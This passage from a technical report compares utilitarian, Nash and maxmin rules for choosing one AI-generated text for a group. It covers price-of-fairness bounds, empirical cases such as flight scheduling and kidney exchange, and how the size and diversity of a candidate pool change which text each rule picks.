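When every possible lottery is available, the frontier of expected scores is the straight line from A to C. The utilitarian rule still picks A for certain. The Nash rule gives A a 52% chance and C the rest, for expected scores of (6.14, 5.38). Maxmin gives A a 47% chance, for an expected score of 5.73 for each member. No rule uses B any more. Some theoretical results also depend on whether lotteries are allowed. For example, the bounds in Cao, Ding and Granot's *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* assume a convex set, so they apply to a pool of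 texts only if lotteries are allowed.

But a second way to apply a rule to a lottery is to compute the rule's value for each possible result and then average those values. Kim and colleagues allow both methods in their work on policies.

| Rule | B for certain | Even lottery, judged before the draw | Even lottery, judged after the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Product | 25 | 33 | 19 |
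| Minimum | 5 | 5.5 | 2 |

The order makes no difference to the sum, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The other two rules rank the lottery above B if they use expected scores, but below B if they use the scores that members actually end up with.

*Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026) gives an extreme example of such a reversal. One way of dividing uncertain goods leaves nobody envying anyone else's share in expectation, but the chance that nobody envies anyone once the outcomes are known is below 1%. Another division in the same example creates envy in expectation but has a 99% chance of leaving nobody envious afterwards.

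### Should fairness be judged before or after the draw?

In 1967 the economist Diamond objected to Harsanyi with an example that *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) describes. A government has one indivisible good and two identical people who want it. It can give the good to the first person or toss a coin. Harsanyi's axioms imply that if the two people's claims are equal, the coin toss is no better than choosing one person, since either way one gets the good and the other gets nothing. Many people think the toss is better because it gives both a fair chance.

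Harsanyi answered in 1975 that people who act for others are bound by "higher standards of rationality" than in their private affairs. The economist Amartya Sen replied that those standards need not include the disputed axiom, as *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) recounts. Epstein and Segal replaced the axiom with one that favours an even coin toss between two options whenever they are equally good for society but members prefer different ones. Together with their other axioms, the new axiom leads to a quadratic function of the members' expected scores that favours balance between those scores.

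In Diamond's example, the coin toss only makes the chances fairer. The lottery between A and C also raises both members' expected scores above what B offers, which seems a stronger reason to accept it. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, argue that it can still be wrong to accept such a lottery. They imagine two children, Adam and Bill, who will go blind without treatment. One medicine leaves both with partial sight, worth 0.8 each. A second gives one child perfect sight, worth 1, and leaves the other with a severe impairment, worth 0.65. Each child is equally likely to get the better result, so the second medicine has a higher expected value for each, 0.825.

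Suppose the person choosing cares enough about the worse-off child to prefer (0.8, 0.8) to (1, 0.65) when she knows who would get what. She would then prefer the first medicine whether she knew that Adam would be the lucky one or that Bill would. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose it now, because she already knows what she would decide with full information.

One objection is that she is overruling everybody, since both children's guardians would choose the second medicine. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve respond that the guardians agree only because they don't know how the draw will turn out. With full information, one of them would always object.

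For the three texts, this means that someone who prefers B to both A and C should turn down the lottery. The argument does not apply to a utilitarian, who ranks B below A and C. It also does not rule out tossing a coin between two options that are equally good but each unequal, as in Diamond's example, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that this can be fairer.

The case for judging beforehand is stronger when decisions are repeated. *On the fair division of a random object* (2019) justifies fairness in expectation by treating one decision as a stand-in for many, and Kim and colleagues recommend using expected scores when a policy will run many times. If a group receives a hundred texts and an even draw between options like A and C decides each one, the members' scores will average close to 6 and 5.5. A member who receives only one text and scores it 2 has no later draw to make up for it.

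## How much of the total can a fairer rule cost?

When a group receives a text other than the utilitarian rule's choice, the members' total score is lower, unless the two texts tie. In the earlier pool where each rule picked a different candidate, the totals were 19 for A, 16 for B and 12 for C. Compared with A, the utilitarian choice, the Nash rule's pick of B lowers the total by 3/19, or 16%, and the maxmin rule's pick of C lowers it by 7/19, or 37%.

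Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, gave this share its name:

price of fairness = (highest possible total − total under the fairer rule) / highest possible total

Bertsimas and colleagues, who had air traffic in mind, wanted to know the most a fairer flight schedule could add to the total cost of delay. When bad weather closes part of the airspace, the US Federal Aviation Administration has to decide which flights wait. Researchers had proposed many schedules that minimise the total cost, but almost none came into use, apparently because some airlines would have lost out.

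### The worst case for each rule

Their answer rests on two assumptions. The first is that the set of achievable scores is convex (free of dents), as it always is when the group can use lotteries, and compact, which means that the scores are bounded and the set includes its own edge. The second assumption is that every member has the same best possible score, which we can set to 1. The price of fairness for n members is then at most:

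- Nash: 1 − (2√n − 1)/n
- maxmin: 1 − 4n/(n + 1)²

Cao and colleagues later found the exact maximum for the Nash rule, which is sometimes a little lower. The maxmin bound was already exact.

| Members | Nash, 2011 bound | Nash, exact maximum | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 30.6% | 30.0% | 44.4% |
| 9 | 44.4% | 44.4% | 64.0% |

With two members, neither rule can reduce the total much. As the number of members, n, grows, the guaranteed share of the best total shrinks roughly as 2/√n under the Nash rule and 4/n under maxmin. For 100 members, the guarantee is only 19% under the Nash rule and 4% under maxmin.

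The maxmin bound has a short proof. Let φ be the highest score that all members can have at once. Because the set of available options is convex, a straight line (or a plane, with more members) touches it at the point where every member scores φ, and the whole set lies on one side. This line gives each member a weight. The weights add up to 1, and no available option has a weighted sum of scores above φ. Each member can reach a score of 1 in some option, so no weight exceeds φ.

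Define each member's shortfall as 1 minus their score under the utilitarian option. The weighted sum of these shortfalls is at least 1 − φ. Since no weight exceeds φ, the unweighted sum is at least (1 − φ)/φ, so the best total is at most n + 1 − 1/φ. The maxmin total is at least nφ, so maxmin keeps at least nφ/(n + 1 − 1/φ) of the best total. This bound is smallest at φ = 2/(n + 1), where it equals 4n/(n + 1)².

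For two members, the worst φ is 2/3. The flat-topped frontier from the previous section, with its corner at (0.5, 1), reaches the bound exactly. The maxmin choice there has a total of 1.33, and the utilitarian choice, which is the corner, has a total of 1.5.

For the Nash rule, let v₁, …, vₙ be the scores it gives. No small step from this point towards another option can raise the sum of the logarithms, so every available option u must satisfy

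u₁/v₁ + … + uₙ/vₙ ≤ n.

Each member can reach a score of 1, so each Nash score must be at least 1/n. Suppose the utilitarian option gives y members a score of 1 and the others nothing. The inequality then forces the Nash scores of those y members to add up to at least y²/n, and the other n − y members have at least 1/n each. Dividing the Nash total by the utilitarian total, y, shows that the Nash rule keeps at least

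y/n + 1/y − 1/n

of the best total. This is smallest when y = √n, which gives the bound.

With nine members, the worst case has y = 3. Bertsimas and colleagues describe it as a network of three links in a row. Three users each need a different link, while the other six need all three links. Giving a unit of capacity to one of the six takes a unit away from each of the first three. The utilitarian rule therefore gives the first three users everything, for a total of 3. The Nash rule gives them 1/3 each and the others 1/9 each, for a total of 1.67.

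Cao and colleagues were able to improve on the earlier result because the number of members who get a full score has to be whole, and √n usually isn't. For three or more members, the exact maximum comes from the same expression, with y set to whichever whole number next to √n gives the larger loss. Two members are a special case, in which the utilitarian rule picks (1, 0.27), the Nash rule picks (0.68, 0.5), and the loss is 6.7%.

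Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, extended the bounds to every α above zero. The price is at most 1 minus the lowest value of

(x^(1+1/α) + n − x) / (x^(1+1/α) + (n − x)x)

for x between 1 and n. Setting α to 1 gives the Nash bound, and letting it grow without limit gives the maxmin bound. For five members, the bound is 22% at α = 0.5, 31% at α = 1, 37% at α = 2 and 41% at α = 5, compared with 44% for maxmin. Most of the possible cost has therefore arrived by the time α reaches 1 or 2.

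### When some members can score higher than others

The ellipse in the previous section violates the second assumption, because member 1 can score up to 2 and member 2 only up to 1. The Nash rule reduces the total by 5% and maxmin reduces it by 20%, well above the 11.1% in the table. Halving member 1's scores makes all the rules agree, so the reduction falls to zero.

Cao and colleagues found that if the members' best possible scores can differ by any amount, the Nash rule can lose a share of the maximum total that approaches 1 − 1/n for n members, which is 50% for two members and 80% for five. The worst case occurs when one member's best possible score is far larger than everyone else's. On a straight frontier from (100, 0) to (0, 1), for example, the utilitarian rule picks (100, 0). The Nash rule gives each member half of their best possible score, (50, 0.5), and loses 49.5% of the total.

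They give the same limit for maxmin, but only for a version that first divides each member's scores by that member's highest score. This version also picks (50, 0.5). Maxmin on the original scores picks (0.99, 0.99) and loses 98% of the total, so the 1 − 1/n limit does not apply to a system that uses maxmin directly on a reward model's scores.

### Choosing one text from a list

A pool of texts does not satisfy the first assumption. When a group of two chooses from three texts, maxmin can reduce the total score by far more than 11.1%, even if both members have the same best possible score.

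| Text | Scores | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.05) | **1.05** | **0.05** | 0.05 |
| B | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.20 | 0.01 | **0.1** |
| C | (0.05, 1) | **1.05** | **0.05** | 0.05 |

Maxmin picks B and gives up 81% of the total to raise the lowest score by 0.05. The Nash and utilitarian rules both rank A and C equally, ahead of B. If the group could toss a coin between A and C, each member would have an expected score of 0.525. Maxmin on expected scores would then choose the coin toss, with no loss in the expected total. The bound holds for convex sets because they always contain such mixtures, but a list of texts doesn't.

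Bertsimas and colleagues give a more extreme example with three options, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (ε, ε), where ε is tiny. Maxmin picks the last option and loses nearly all of the total. The Nash rule also picks it, but only because the zeros make the other two products zero.

However, the Nash rule can give up this much of the total even when no score is exactly zero. It gives up nothing when the low scores of A and C are 0.05. If those scores fall to 0.005, the products for A and C also fall to 0.005, which is below B's 0.01, so the rule switches to B and gives up 80% of the total.

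Ordinary rating scales limit the loss only slightly. Suppose five members rate six statements from 1 to 7. Each of the first five statements gets a 1 from a different member and a 7 from everyone else, and the sixth gets a 2 from everybody. Maxmin picks the sixth, with a total of 10 instead of 29. This is a 66% loss, compared with a bound of 44% for five members in a convex set. The Nash rule picks one of the first five, because the product of the ratings is 2,401 for each of them and 32 for the sixth.

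### Sharing time between texts

When a group can divide time, money or probability among shared options, the set of possible outcomes is again convex. *Price of Fairness in Budget Division and Probabilistic Social Choice* (Michorzewski, Peters and Skowron, 2020) studies this case with approvals, where a member's score is the share that goes to options they approve of. Its guarantees depend on m, the number of options, instead of on the number of members. The Nash rule keeps at least 2/√m − 2/m of the best total, while the egalitarian rule, which is maxmin applied to these shares, may keep as little as 1/m.

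Which of the two bounds is tighter depends on the number of options and members. With four options and 1,000 members, the bound that uses only the number of members limits the Nash rule's loss to 94% of the total, while the bound that uses the number of options limits it to 50%. With four options and four members, the bound based on members is tighter, at 25%.

In one example, four members divide a budget among options a, b, c and d. The first member approves of a and b, the second of a and c, the third of a and d, and the fourth of b, c and d. The utilitarian rule spends the whole budget on a, which leaves the fourth member with nothing.

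| Rule | Spent on a | Spent on b, c and d together | Total | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 100% | 0% | 3.00 | 0% |
| Nash | 62.5% | 37.5% | 2.63 | 12.5% |
| Egalitarian | 40% | 60% | 2.40 | 20% |

The egalitarian rule does worse in general because it ignores the size of each camp. When one camp has a thousand people and the other has one, the rule loses almost half the total.

### The price of a rule and the price of a property

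At about the same time, *The Efficiency of Fair Division* (Caragiannis and colleagues, 2012) defined the price of fairness for a property of the outcome, such as nobody envying anyone else's share, instead of for a rule. This price is the highest possible total divided by the highest total that any outcome with the property can reach, taking the largest such ratio over all problems of a given size. A loss of 81% corresponds to a ratio of 5.25 on this scale.

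Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm (2014), in *Price of Fairness in Kidney Exchange*, call the two concepts "essentially identical", but the concepts can give different figures for the same problem. In the budget example, suppose fairness only requires that each of the four members get a score of at least a quarter. Spending 75% on a meets this requirement with the smallest loss, 8%, for a total of 2.75. The Nash and egalitarian rules also meet it, but they lose 12.5% and 20%. The price of a property is thus the smallest loss needed to satisfy it, and a particular rule that satisfies it may lose more.

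Michorzewski and colleagues show that even this weak requirement can greatly reduce the total. For any number of options m, they construct a case where every outcome that gives each of the n members at least 1/n keeps at most 2/√m of the best total. The Nash rule meets several stronger guarantees for groups of members and still keeps at least 2/√m − 2/m of the best total, so these guarantees need not make the worst case much worse.

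### What fairness costs in practice

The bounds grow with the size of the group, but the typical loss may shrink. *Optimal Voting* (Armstrong and Mattei, 2026) analyses average cases in which voters draw their scores independently from one distribution that favours no option. As the number of voters grows, all the options approach the same expected welfare, so it matters less which one wins. For example, if 100 members' scores for 16 texts were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, even picking a text at random would lose only about 9% of the best total. This may not hold for real scores, which are less independent because people who share an opinion tend to like the same statements.

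Dickerson and colleagues tested a fair rule on real data from the US national kidney exchange, in which patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. About 60% of the patients were "highly sensitized", meaning that their bodies would reject most kidneys. The rule, which is neither Nash nor maxmin, first matches as many of these patients as possible and only then maximizes the total.

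In theory, this should reduce the total very little. In a large enough pool, the only real losses come from highly sensitized patients with blood type O whose donors have type AB, since matching one of them displaces one other patient. Dickerson and colleagues put the loss at no more than 2/33, or about 6%, and at about 1.5% with the mix of blood types in the United States. On the exchange's actual data, however, they found the loss was "frequently far from zero". The theoretical result assumes a pool that grows without limit and has plenty of compatible donors, and real pools are much smaller. In response, *Balancing Lexicographic Fairness and a Utilitarian Objective With Application to Kidney Exchange* (McElfresh and Dickerson, 2018) proposes a rule with one parameter for limiting the loss.

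Cao and colleagues report that Hasankhani and Khademi (2022) modelled the US heart transplant system under the Nash and maxmin rules and found that the Nash rule reduced the total less, as the bounds would suggest.

In a 2012 paper, Bertsimas and colleagues returned to air traffic, using records from two days of severe weather. They rescheduled about 4,000 flights by four airlines and scored each airline by the minutes of delay it saved compared with the existing first-come, first-served policy. On the first day, the total saving was 6.6% lower than the maximum under the Nash rule and 8.5% lower under maxmin. For four members, the upper bounds on this loss are 25% and 36%, respectively.

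They then counted each passenger's delay instead of each flight's. Two of the airlines carried about 1.6 times as many passengers per flight as the others, so the airlines' best possible scores were no longer equal. The share of the total lost rose to 23% under the Nash rule and 31% under maxmin, although the airlines, flights and weather were the same. Changing what was counted affected the loss more than switching between the two fairer rules did.

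### Small prices and large gains

The price of fairness measures the size of a loss, so it can't show how often two rules pick different texts. A rule that departs from the utilitarian choice in every pool and loses 1% of the total each time has the same average price as one that departs in one pool out of fifty and loses 50% there. The price can also be zero when the picks differ. If two texts score (10, 0) and (5, 5), their totals tie, but choosing the second text over the first raises the second member's score from 0 to 5.

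It also leaves out what the worst-off member gains. This is easiest to see in the first day's flight data, which are measured in minutes of delay saved.

| Rule | Airline 1 | Airline 2 | Airline 3 | Airline 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0 | 990 | 990 | 2,250 | 4,230 |
| Nash | 892.5 | 922.5 | 922.5 | 1,215 | 3,952.5 |
| Maxmin | 967.5 | 967.5 | 967.5 | 967.5 | 3,870 |

Under the utilitarian schedule, Airline 1 saves nothing. The maxmin schedule saves it 967.5 minutes and lowers the total by 360 minutes. Most of the change is a transfer from Airline 4, which gives up 1,282.5 minutes, and a transfer doesn't change the total. On the second day, two airlines save nothing under the utilitarian schedule. The maxmin schedule saves each of them 787.5 minutes and lowers the total by 5.6%.

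Bertsimas and colleagues therefore defined a second measure, the price of efficiency, which is the share of the highest possible minimum score that a group loses by using another rule instead of maxmin. On the first day, the price of efficiency was 100% for the utilitarian rule and 8% for the Nash rule. *Price of Fairness in Budget Division for Egalitarian Social Welfare* (2020) also looks at the lowest score instead of the total.

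For the Nash rule, under the same assumptions as before, the general bound on the worst-off member's loss relative to maxmin becomes 1 − (2n − 1)/n², which is 25% for two members and 64% for five. The rule's worst-case losses in the total are much smaller, at 6.7% and 30%. The flat-topped frontier from earlier reaches the 25% limit. The Nash and utilitarian rules both pick (0.5, 1) there, so the Nash rule's price of fairness is zero, but the worse-off member gets a quarter less than under maxmin.

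## How do the number and variety of candidate outputs change the answer?

The worst cases in the last section came from hand-picked scores. To see how often the rules disagree in a more ordinary pool, we can draw the scores at random and calculate the chance that two rules pick different texts. The rates and averages for random scores in this section were calculated for this report from a simple model, not measured in real pools.

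### Two members and two candidates

Suppose two members each score two candidates, and all four scores come independently from the same symmetric distribution, such as a bell curve. Call the scores a, b, c and d, from lowest to highest. The candidate with score a is equally likely to have b, c or d as its other score. If the candidates' scores are (a, b) and (c, d), or (a, c) and (b, d), the second candidate has both the higher minimum and the higher maximum, so every rule picks it.

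The two rules can disagree only when the pairs are (a, d) and (b, c), which happens in a third of cases. Maxmin then picks (b, c). The utilitarian rule picks (a, d) if a + d is larger than b + c, which by symmetry has a 50% chance. They therefore disagree in exactly 1/6 of cases.

Without symmetry, the rules can disagree in anywhere from 0 to 1/3 of cases. If most scores are low and a few are very high (an exponential distribution), the highest score is often far ahead of the rest, and the rules disagree in 25% of cases. If most scores are high and a few are very low, they disagree in 8%.

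When the utilitarian and maxmin rules choose differently between two candidates, the Nash rule's choice must match one of theirs. In a group of two with scores spread evenly between 0 and some maximum, it matches each equally often, so it differs from each in one case out of 12. The utilitarian and maxmin rules differ more often in larger groups. With five members and independent scores from a bell curve, they choose different candidates in about a quarter of cases, and the rate approaches a half as the group grows.

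### Quality that everyone values

Real scores are not independent, because people who disagree about politics can still all dislike a draft that misses the question and like one that is clear. The correlation ρ between two members' scores for the same candidate measures this dependence. If each score is the sum of a quality that both members value equally and a personal taste, ρ is the share of the variance that comes from quality. It is 0.5 when quality and taste have equal variance, and 0.8 when quality has four times the variance of taste. The correlation is negative when what pleases one member tends to displease the other.

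For normally distributed scores with equal means and spreads, the utilitarian and maxmin rules disagree over two candidates at a rate of

(1/π) arccos ρ − (2/π) arcsin(½√(1 − ρ)).

| Correlation between members | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% |
| 0 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 6% |

The formula follows from the fact that the lower of two scores equals half their total minus half the gap between them. The maxmin choice therefore differs from the utilitarian choice when the utilitarian candidate's gap exceeds the other candidate's by more than its total does. With normally distributed scores, totals and gaps are independent. The variance of the totals is proportional to 1 + ρ, and the variance of the signed gaps (member 1's score minus member 2's) is proportional to 1 − ρ, so a higher correlation makes the totals vary more and the gaps smaller.

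The difference in size between two gaps equals the sum or the difference of the signed gaps, whichever is closer to zero. The disagreement rate is therefore half the chance that the first of three independent normal variables is closest to zero, where their variances are proportional to 1 + ρ, 1 − ρ and 1 − ρ. When ρ is 0, all three are equally likely to be closest, so the rate is half of 1/3, or 1/6.

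Better drafts could make the aggregation rules select different outputs more often. If a model rarely writes a bad draft, the candidates vary little in quality, and the remaining differences between them are mostly matters of taste.

### What a larger pool does

Adding a text to a pool can never lower the value that a rule maximises, but it can lower other measures, such as the total score or one member's score. In the first example in this report's opening section, maxmin would choose B from a pool of only A and B, giving a lowest score of 3 and a total of 16. Adding C makes maxmin switch to C, which raises the lowest score to 4 but cuts the total to 12. Adding A to a pool of B and C makes the utilitarian rule switch from B to A, which cuts member 3's score from 3 to 1.

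On average, though, a larger pool raises both the total score and the worse-off member's score. The next table gives averages for two members with independent normal scores. The unit is one standard deviation of a member's scores, and zero is the average draft.

| Pool size | Total, utilitarian | Total, maxmin | Worse-off member, utilitarian | Worse-off member, maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.69 | −0.17 | −0.10 |
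| 16 | 2.50 | 2.27 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 4.32 | 1.73 | 1.97 |

The utilitarian and maxmin rules pick different texts in about 39% of pools with 16 candidates, up from 17% with two. But using maxmin sacrifices a smaller share of the utilitarian rule's gain in total score over an average draft as the pool grows: 14% with two candidates, 9% with 16 and 6% with 1,000. A larger pool is more likely to contain a text that scores well with both members, so choosing a balanced text lowers the total only slightly.

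Adding candidates narrows the average gap between the two members' scores under maxmin, from 0.88 with two candidates to 0.57 with 16 and 0.38 with 1,000. Under the utilitarian rule, the gap averages 1.13 at every pool size, because with normal scores the size of the total is unrelated to how evenly it is divided.

These results depend on scores having no ceiling. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best texts in a large pool score close to 1 for both members, which leaves no room for a wide gap between them. The disagreement rate then levels off at 1 − π/4, or about 21%. The worse-off member's shortfall from a perfect score is only 6% larger under the utilitarian rule than under maxmin, and both shortfalls shrink towards zero.

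With yes-or-no approval, the three rules are more likely to agree when the pool is larger, because the pool is more likely to contain a text that everyone approves of, and any such text is a winner under all three. Suppose five members each have an independent 70% chance of approving any given text. A single text then has a 17% chance of unanimous approval. The chance that at least one text is unanimously approved is 52% in a pool of four and 95% in a pool of 16. So whether more candidates produce more disagreement between the rules depends partly on how finely the members, or a reward model, can score them.

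### How alike are a model's outputs?

These calculations treat candidates as independent draws, but several drafts from one language model may say nearly the same thing. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) gave 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages to 23 models with downloadable weights and sampled each model 50 times per prompt. They converted the answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were, with 1 as the maximum.

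| Two answers to the same prompt | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Same model, sampled twice | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

Drawing a whole pool from one model therefore gives less variety than drawing from several. The models' answers were about four times as long as the people's, which might have inflated the similarity. But when the researchers cut every answer to 500 characters, the gap between one model and several people was nearly the same on a simpler measure based on shared four-character strings.

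When a group chooses among drafts from different models, the drafts may differ more in wording than in content. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compares the distance between different models' responses with the distance between responses from the same model. On its scale, higher values mean that switching models adds less variety. The values are 0.905 and 0.805 on two measures of meaning, and 0.341 and 0.505 on two measures of word overlap.

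Researchers disagree about how strong this sameness is. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues named it the "artificial hivemind" and treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that 20–32% of pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas also exceeded 0.8. Texts on the same subject resemble each other even when their ideas differ. The original pairs still passed the threshold two to three times as often, so a shared subject does not explain all of the similarity.

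Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models for a metaphor about time. About 80% of the 750 responses compared it to a river, but the rest included pickpockets, sculptors and glaciers. A larger pool of candidates is more likely to include these rarer ideas. An idea that turns up in 3% of responses has a 39% chance of appearing at least once in 16 independent draws and a 78% chance in 50.

Making the drafts more similar doesn't make the rules agree, though they may then disagree over drafts that nobody can tell apart. If we halve every difference between the drafts' scores in the random model, the rules still pick the same texts, and only the amount at stake changes. Very similar drafts can even raise the disagreement rate. This can happen when one member dislikes every draft so much that they are always the worst off, because maxmin then picks that member's favourite and ignores everyone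 else. In that situation, if the members' preferences between two drafts are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, maxmin and the utilitarian rule pick different drafts in 25% of cases with two members and in 35% with five.

### Which values reach the pool

Similarity between texts is only indirect evidence of whether models' outputs cover what people want, because two statements about a tax can share most of their words and take opposite sides. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a study led from Meta, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) tested this coverage more directly and produced a dataset called Community Alignment.

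Researchers surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four responses to each. Three responses came from a hand-curated set, with one at each end of a value dimension and a balanced one in between. The fourth was a model's default answer. The analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey: secular-rational against traditional values, and self-expression (individual autonomy) against survival (economic and physical security).

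People within every country varied widely on both dimensions, while 21 language models answering in English almost always leaned towards secular and self-expression values. Only 41% of people had preferences within the range the models covered. A judge model classified the responses and agreed with the researchers' labels in 80–91% of cases.

Random variation in word choice need not produce variation in values, and sampling a model several times did little to widen the range of values expressed. Among four responses drawn at temperature 1, a setting that gives a fair amount of randomness, at least one was traditional in only 15% of cases and at least one expressed survival values in 30%. Raising the temperature from zero did not steadily widen the range.

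Zhang and colleagues proposed negatively correlated sampling, in which having one kind of response in the pool makes another of the same kind less likely. They implemented it by giving a model a single prompt, "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." Although the prompt doesn't name the values, the share of pools with a traditional response rose to 60%, and the share with a survival response to 53%.

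By a rough calculation, four negatively correlated responses cover traditional values better than 16 independent ones. If four independent draws include a traditional response 15% of the time, 16 draws include one at most 1 − 0.85⁴, or 48%, of the time. The true figure is lower if some prompts rarely produce such responses, which seems likely. For survival values the corresponding bound is 76%, so 16 independent draws might do better than four negatively correlated ones.

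The variety of candidates also affects the reward model that supplies the scores. Zhang and colleagues trained models to favour each of the four values, using comparisons between candidate responses. With ordinary samples, even from 21 different models, the trained models beat the originals little more often than chance. With negatively correlated samples from one model, they won about 70–90% of the time. The same judge labelled the training data and decided the winners, so these rates may overstate how much people would notice. Still, a reward model can hardly learn that two members want different things if the responses it trains on never differ in that respect. It may then predict similar scores for both members, so the rules will choose the same output even though the members' preferences differ.

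A group that needs one text should have a pool that includes a balanced response as well as responses reflecting diverse values. The earlier pool had three texts, with scores of (10, 2), (5, 5) and (2, 9). A prompt for diverse values might well produce only the first and the third, which each suit one member. Without the second text, either text maxmin picks gives one member a score of 2. The survey's curated sets included a balanced response by design, but a model asked for diversity may not write one.

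### How many samples are enough?

DeepMind's Habermas Machine drafts 16 statements at a time for a group and selects among them by voting. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) asked in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* whether 16 is enough to find common ground. Their standard gives every coalition a veto in proportion to its size. A coalition with 30% of the members can block a statement if they all prefer more than 70% of what the model might write to it. A tolerance ε loosens the standard by raising this threshold to 70% plus ε.

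Some statement always survives these vetoes. If each of n members in turn strikes out their least favourite (1 − ε)/n of the model's possible output, a share ε is left, and no coalition can block anything in it. Each random draw therefore has at least an ε chance of being acceptable. If ε is about 0.17, 16 draws have at least a 95% chance of including an acceptable statement. At that value of ε, the 30% coalition can veto only statements that its members all rank below 87% of the alternatives.

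Recognising an acceptable statement takes far more samples than generating one. Chooi and colleagues prove this with a population split evenly between two statements, one of which the model generates slightly more often. Only the more common statement meets the standard, and identifying it is like detecting a slight bias in a coin. The number of draws needed grows with 1/ε², compared with 1/ε for generating an acceptable statement. For ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, about 30 draws are enough to contain an acceptable statement, while the formula that guarantees identifying one gives about 10,800. The larger number is a worst-case guarantee, and many groups would need fewer draws.

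The veto standard depends on how often the model writes each kind of text, but the utilitarian, Nash and maxmin rules do not. Those three rules rate each text only by its own scores, so adding exact copies of a text doesn't change which text they choose. If 15 of 16 drafts are near-copies, the three rules are in effect choosing between two texts.

Pool size can also change how strict a rule is. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studied rules that return every option a society could accept, instead of a single winner, in simulated elections with 50 voters and between 5 and 50 candidates. One rule, which combines minority vetoes with comparisons between candidates, accepted 15–20% of a pool of five but only about 3.5% of a pool of 50. Another accepts any candidate whose average score exceeds the voters' average approval threshold, which makes it the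 closest to the utilitarian rule. The share of candidates it accepted rose from 19% with five candidates to nearly 40% with 40.

The same simulations used artificial voters and rules other than these three, but they illustrate how the number of candidates can affect unanimity. The smallest pools never contained a candidate that all 50 voters approved of, while some of the larger ones did. Unanimity can be easier to reach in real groups. In a dataset of AI responses to ethical questions, Dong and colleagues found that 175 of 319 prompts had at least one response, out of four, that no annotator had flagged as unacceptable. The 319 prompts exclude those where nobody objected to any response.

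### Building the fairness goal into the writing

A system could also apply a rule while it writes, since the pool may not contain a good compromise. Blair and Larson treat writing as a path through a tree in which each branch adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. Each member's score for a whole text again comes from a model prompted with that member's opinion, and is the product of the probabilities the model gives to the tokens along the path.

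In the paper's example, one member wants solar power and the other wants nuclear. After "We should", both members' models give "invest in clean energy" a probability of 0.7. They then give "with a diverse portfolio" probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, so the full statement scores 0.56 for the first member and 0.63 for the second. "Go nuclear" scores 0.20 and 0.60. The diverse portfolio statement wins under every rule, but only if the search finds it. Without it, the best available score for the worse-off member is 0.20.

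No search can visit the whole tree, since the number of paths multiplies with every token. Blair and Larson prove that there is no limit to how much worse the result can be when the search leaves out texts, and their proof needs only two members and two texts. Suppose both members score one text 0.9 and the other 0.03. If the search drops the first text, the product of the scores falls from 0.81 to 0.0009, a factor of 900. Lower scores for the second text would make the factor larger, and it has no limit because the scores are probabilities, which can be arbitrarily close to zero. The theorem concerns the Nash rule applied to lotteries, but a lottery does not help when only one text is left. If two members instead rate texts from 1 to 7, the product can fall by a factor of at most 49.

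Blair and Larson use two kinds of search to pursue the maxmin goal for a single statement. Beam search keeps the four most promising unfinished statements, extends each by several likely tokens, scores the results by the satisfaction of the group's least satisfied member, and keeps the best four. Finite lookahead examines every continuation up to four tokens ahead, adds only the first token of the best one, and then repeats. In both methods, a model tidies up the finished text.

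They compared these searches with best of four, the maxmin choice among four complete statements. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a member's model assigns the text a higher probability. The worst-off member's perplexity averaged 2.87 with beam search, 4.18 with lookahead and 6.35 with best of four. A perplexity of 2.87 corresponds to a typical token probability of 35%, and 6.35 corresponds to 16%.

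This test covered only three questions, with three runs each. One model with 8 billion parameters wrote the statements, represented the members and measured the results. No human rated the statements, and the searches optimised nearly the same quantity that the test measured.

An example from Blair and Larson shows what average perplexity can miss. Five people answered the question "Are we living in a golden age of democracy?", and two of them plainly said yes. Beam search produced a statement that begins "We are not living in a golden age of democracy". The best-of-four statement acknowledged both sides, noting that much of the world has more democratic freedom than in the past while calling for more accountable government. Yet beam search had a much better average perplexity on this question, 3.22 against 8.57 (lower is better). A short, predictable sentence can score well even when it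 contradicts a person it is supposed to satisfy.

Four candidates is also a small pool for comparison. Blair and Larson varied the number of complete statements to choose from in a further experiment, which used a different model and five other questions.

| Method | Worst-off member's perplexity |
|---|---|
| One statement | 18.59 |
| Best of 5 | 9.75 |
| Best of 10 | 9.03 |
| Best of 20 | 6.92 |
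| Best of 50 | 7.43 |
| Beam search, keeping 4 | 7.84 |
| Beam search, keeping 8 | 12.56 |

Most of the improvement came within the first 20 statements, and the small rise at 50 is well within the variation between runs. Best of 50 slightly outperformed beam search. It also did better when a second model measured the perplexity (7.58 against 10.16) and when GPT-4.1 ranked the statements on each member's behalf. Beam search still did worse when it kept more unfinished statements. Blair and Larson suggest that it discards promising statements too early, because it has to judge them before they are complete.

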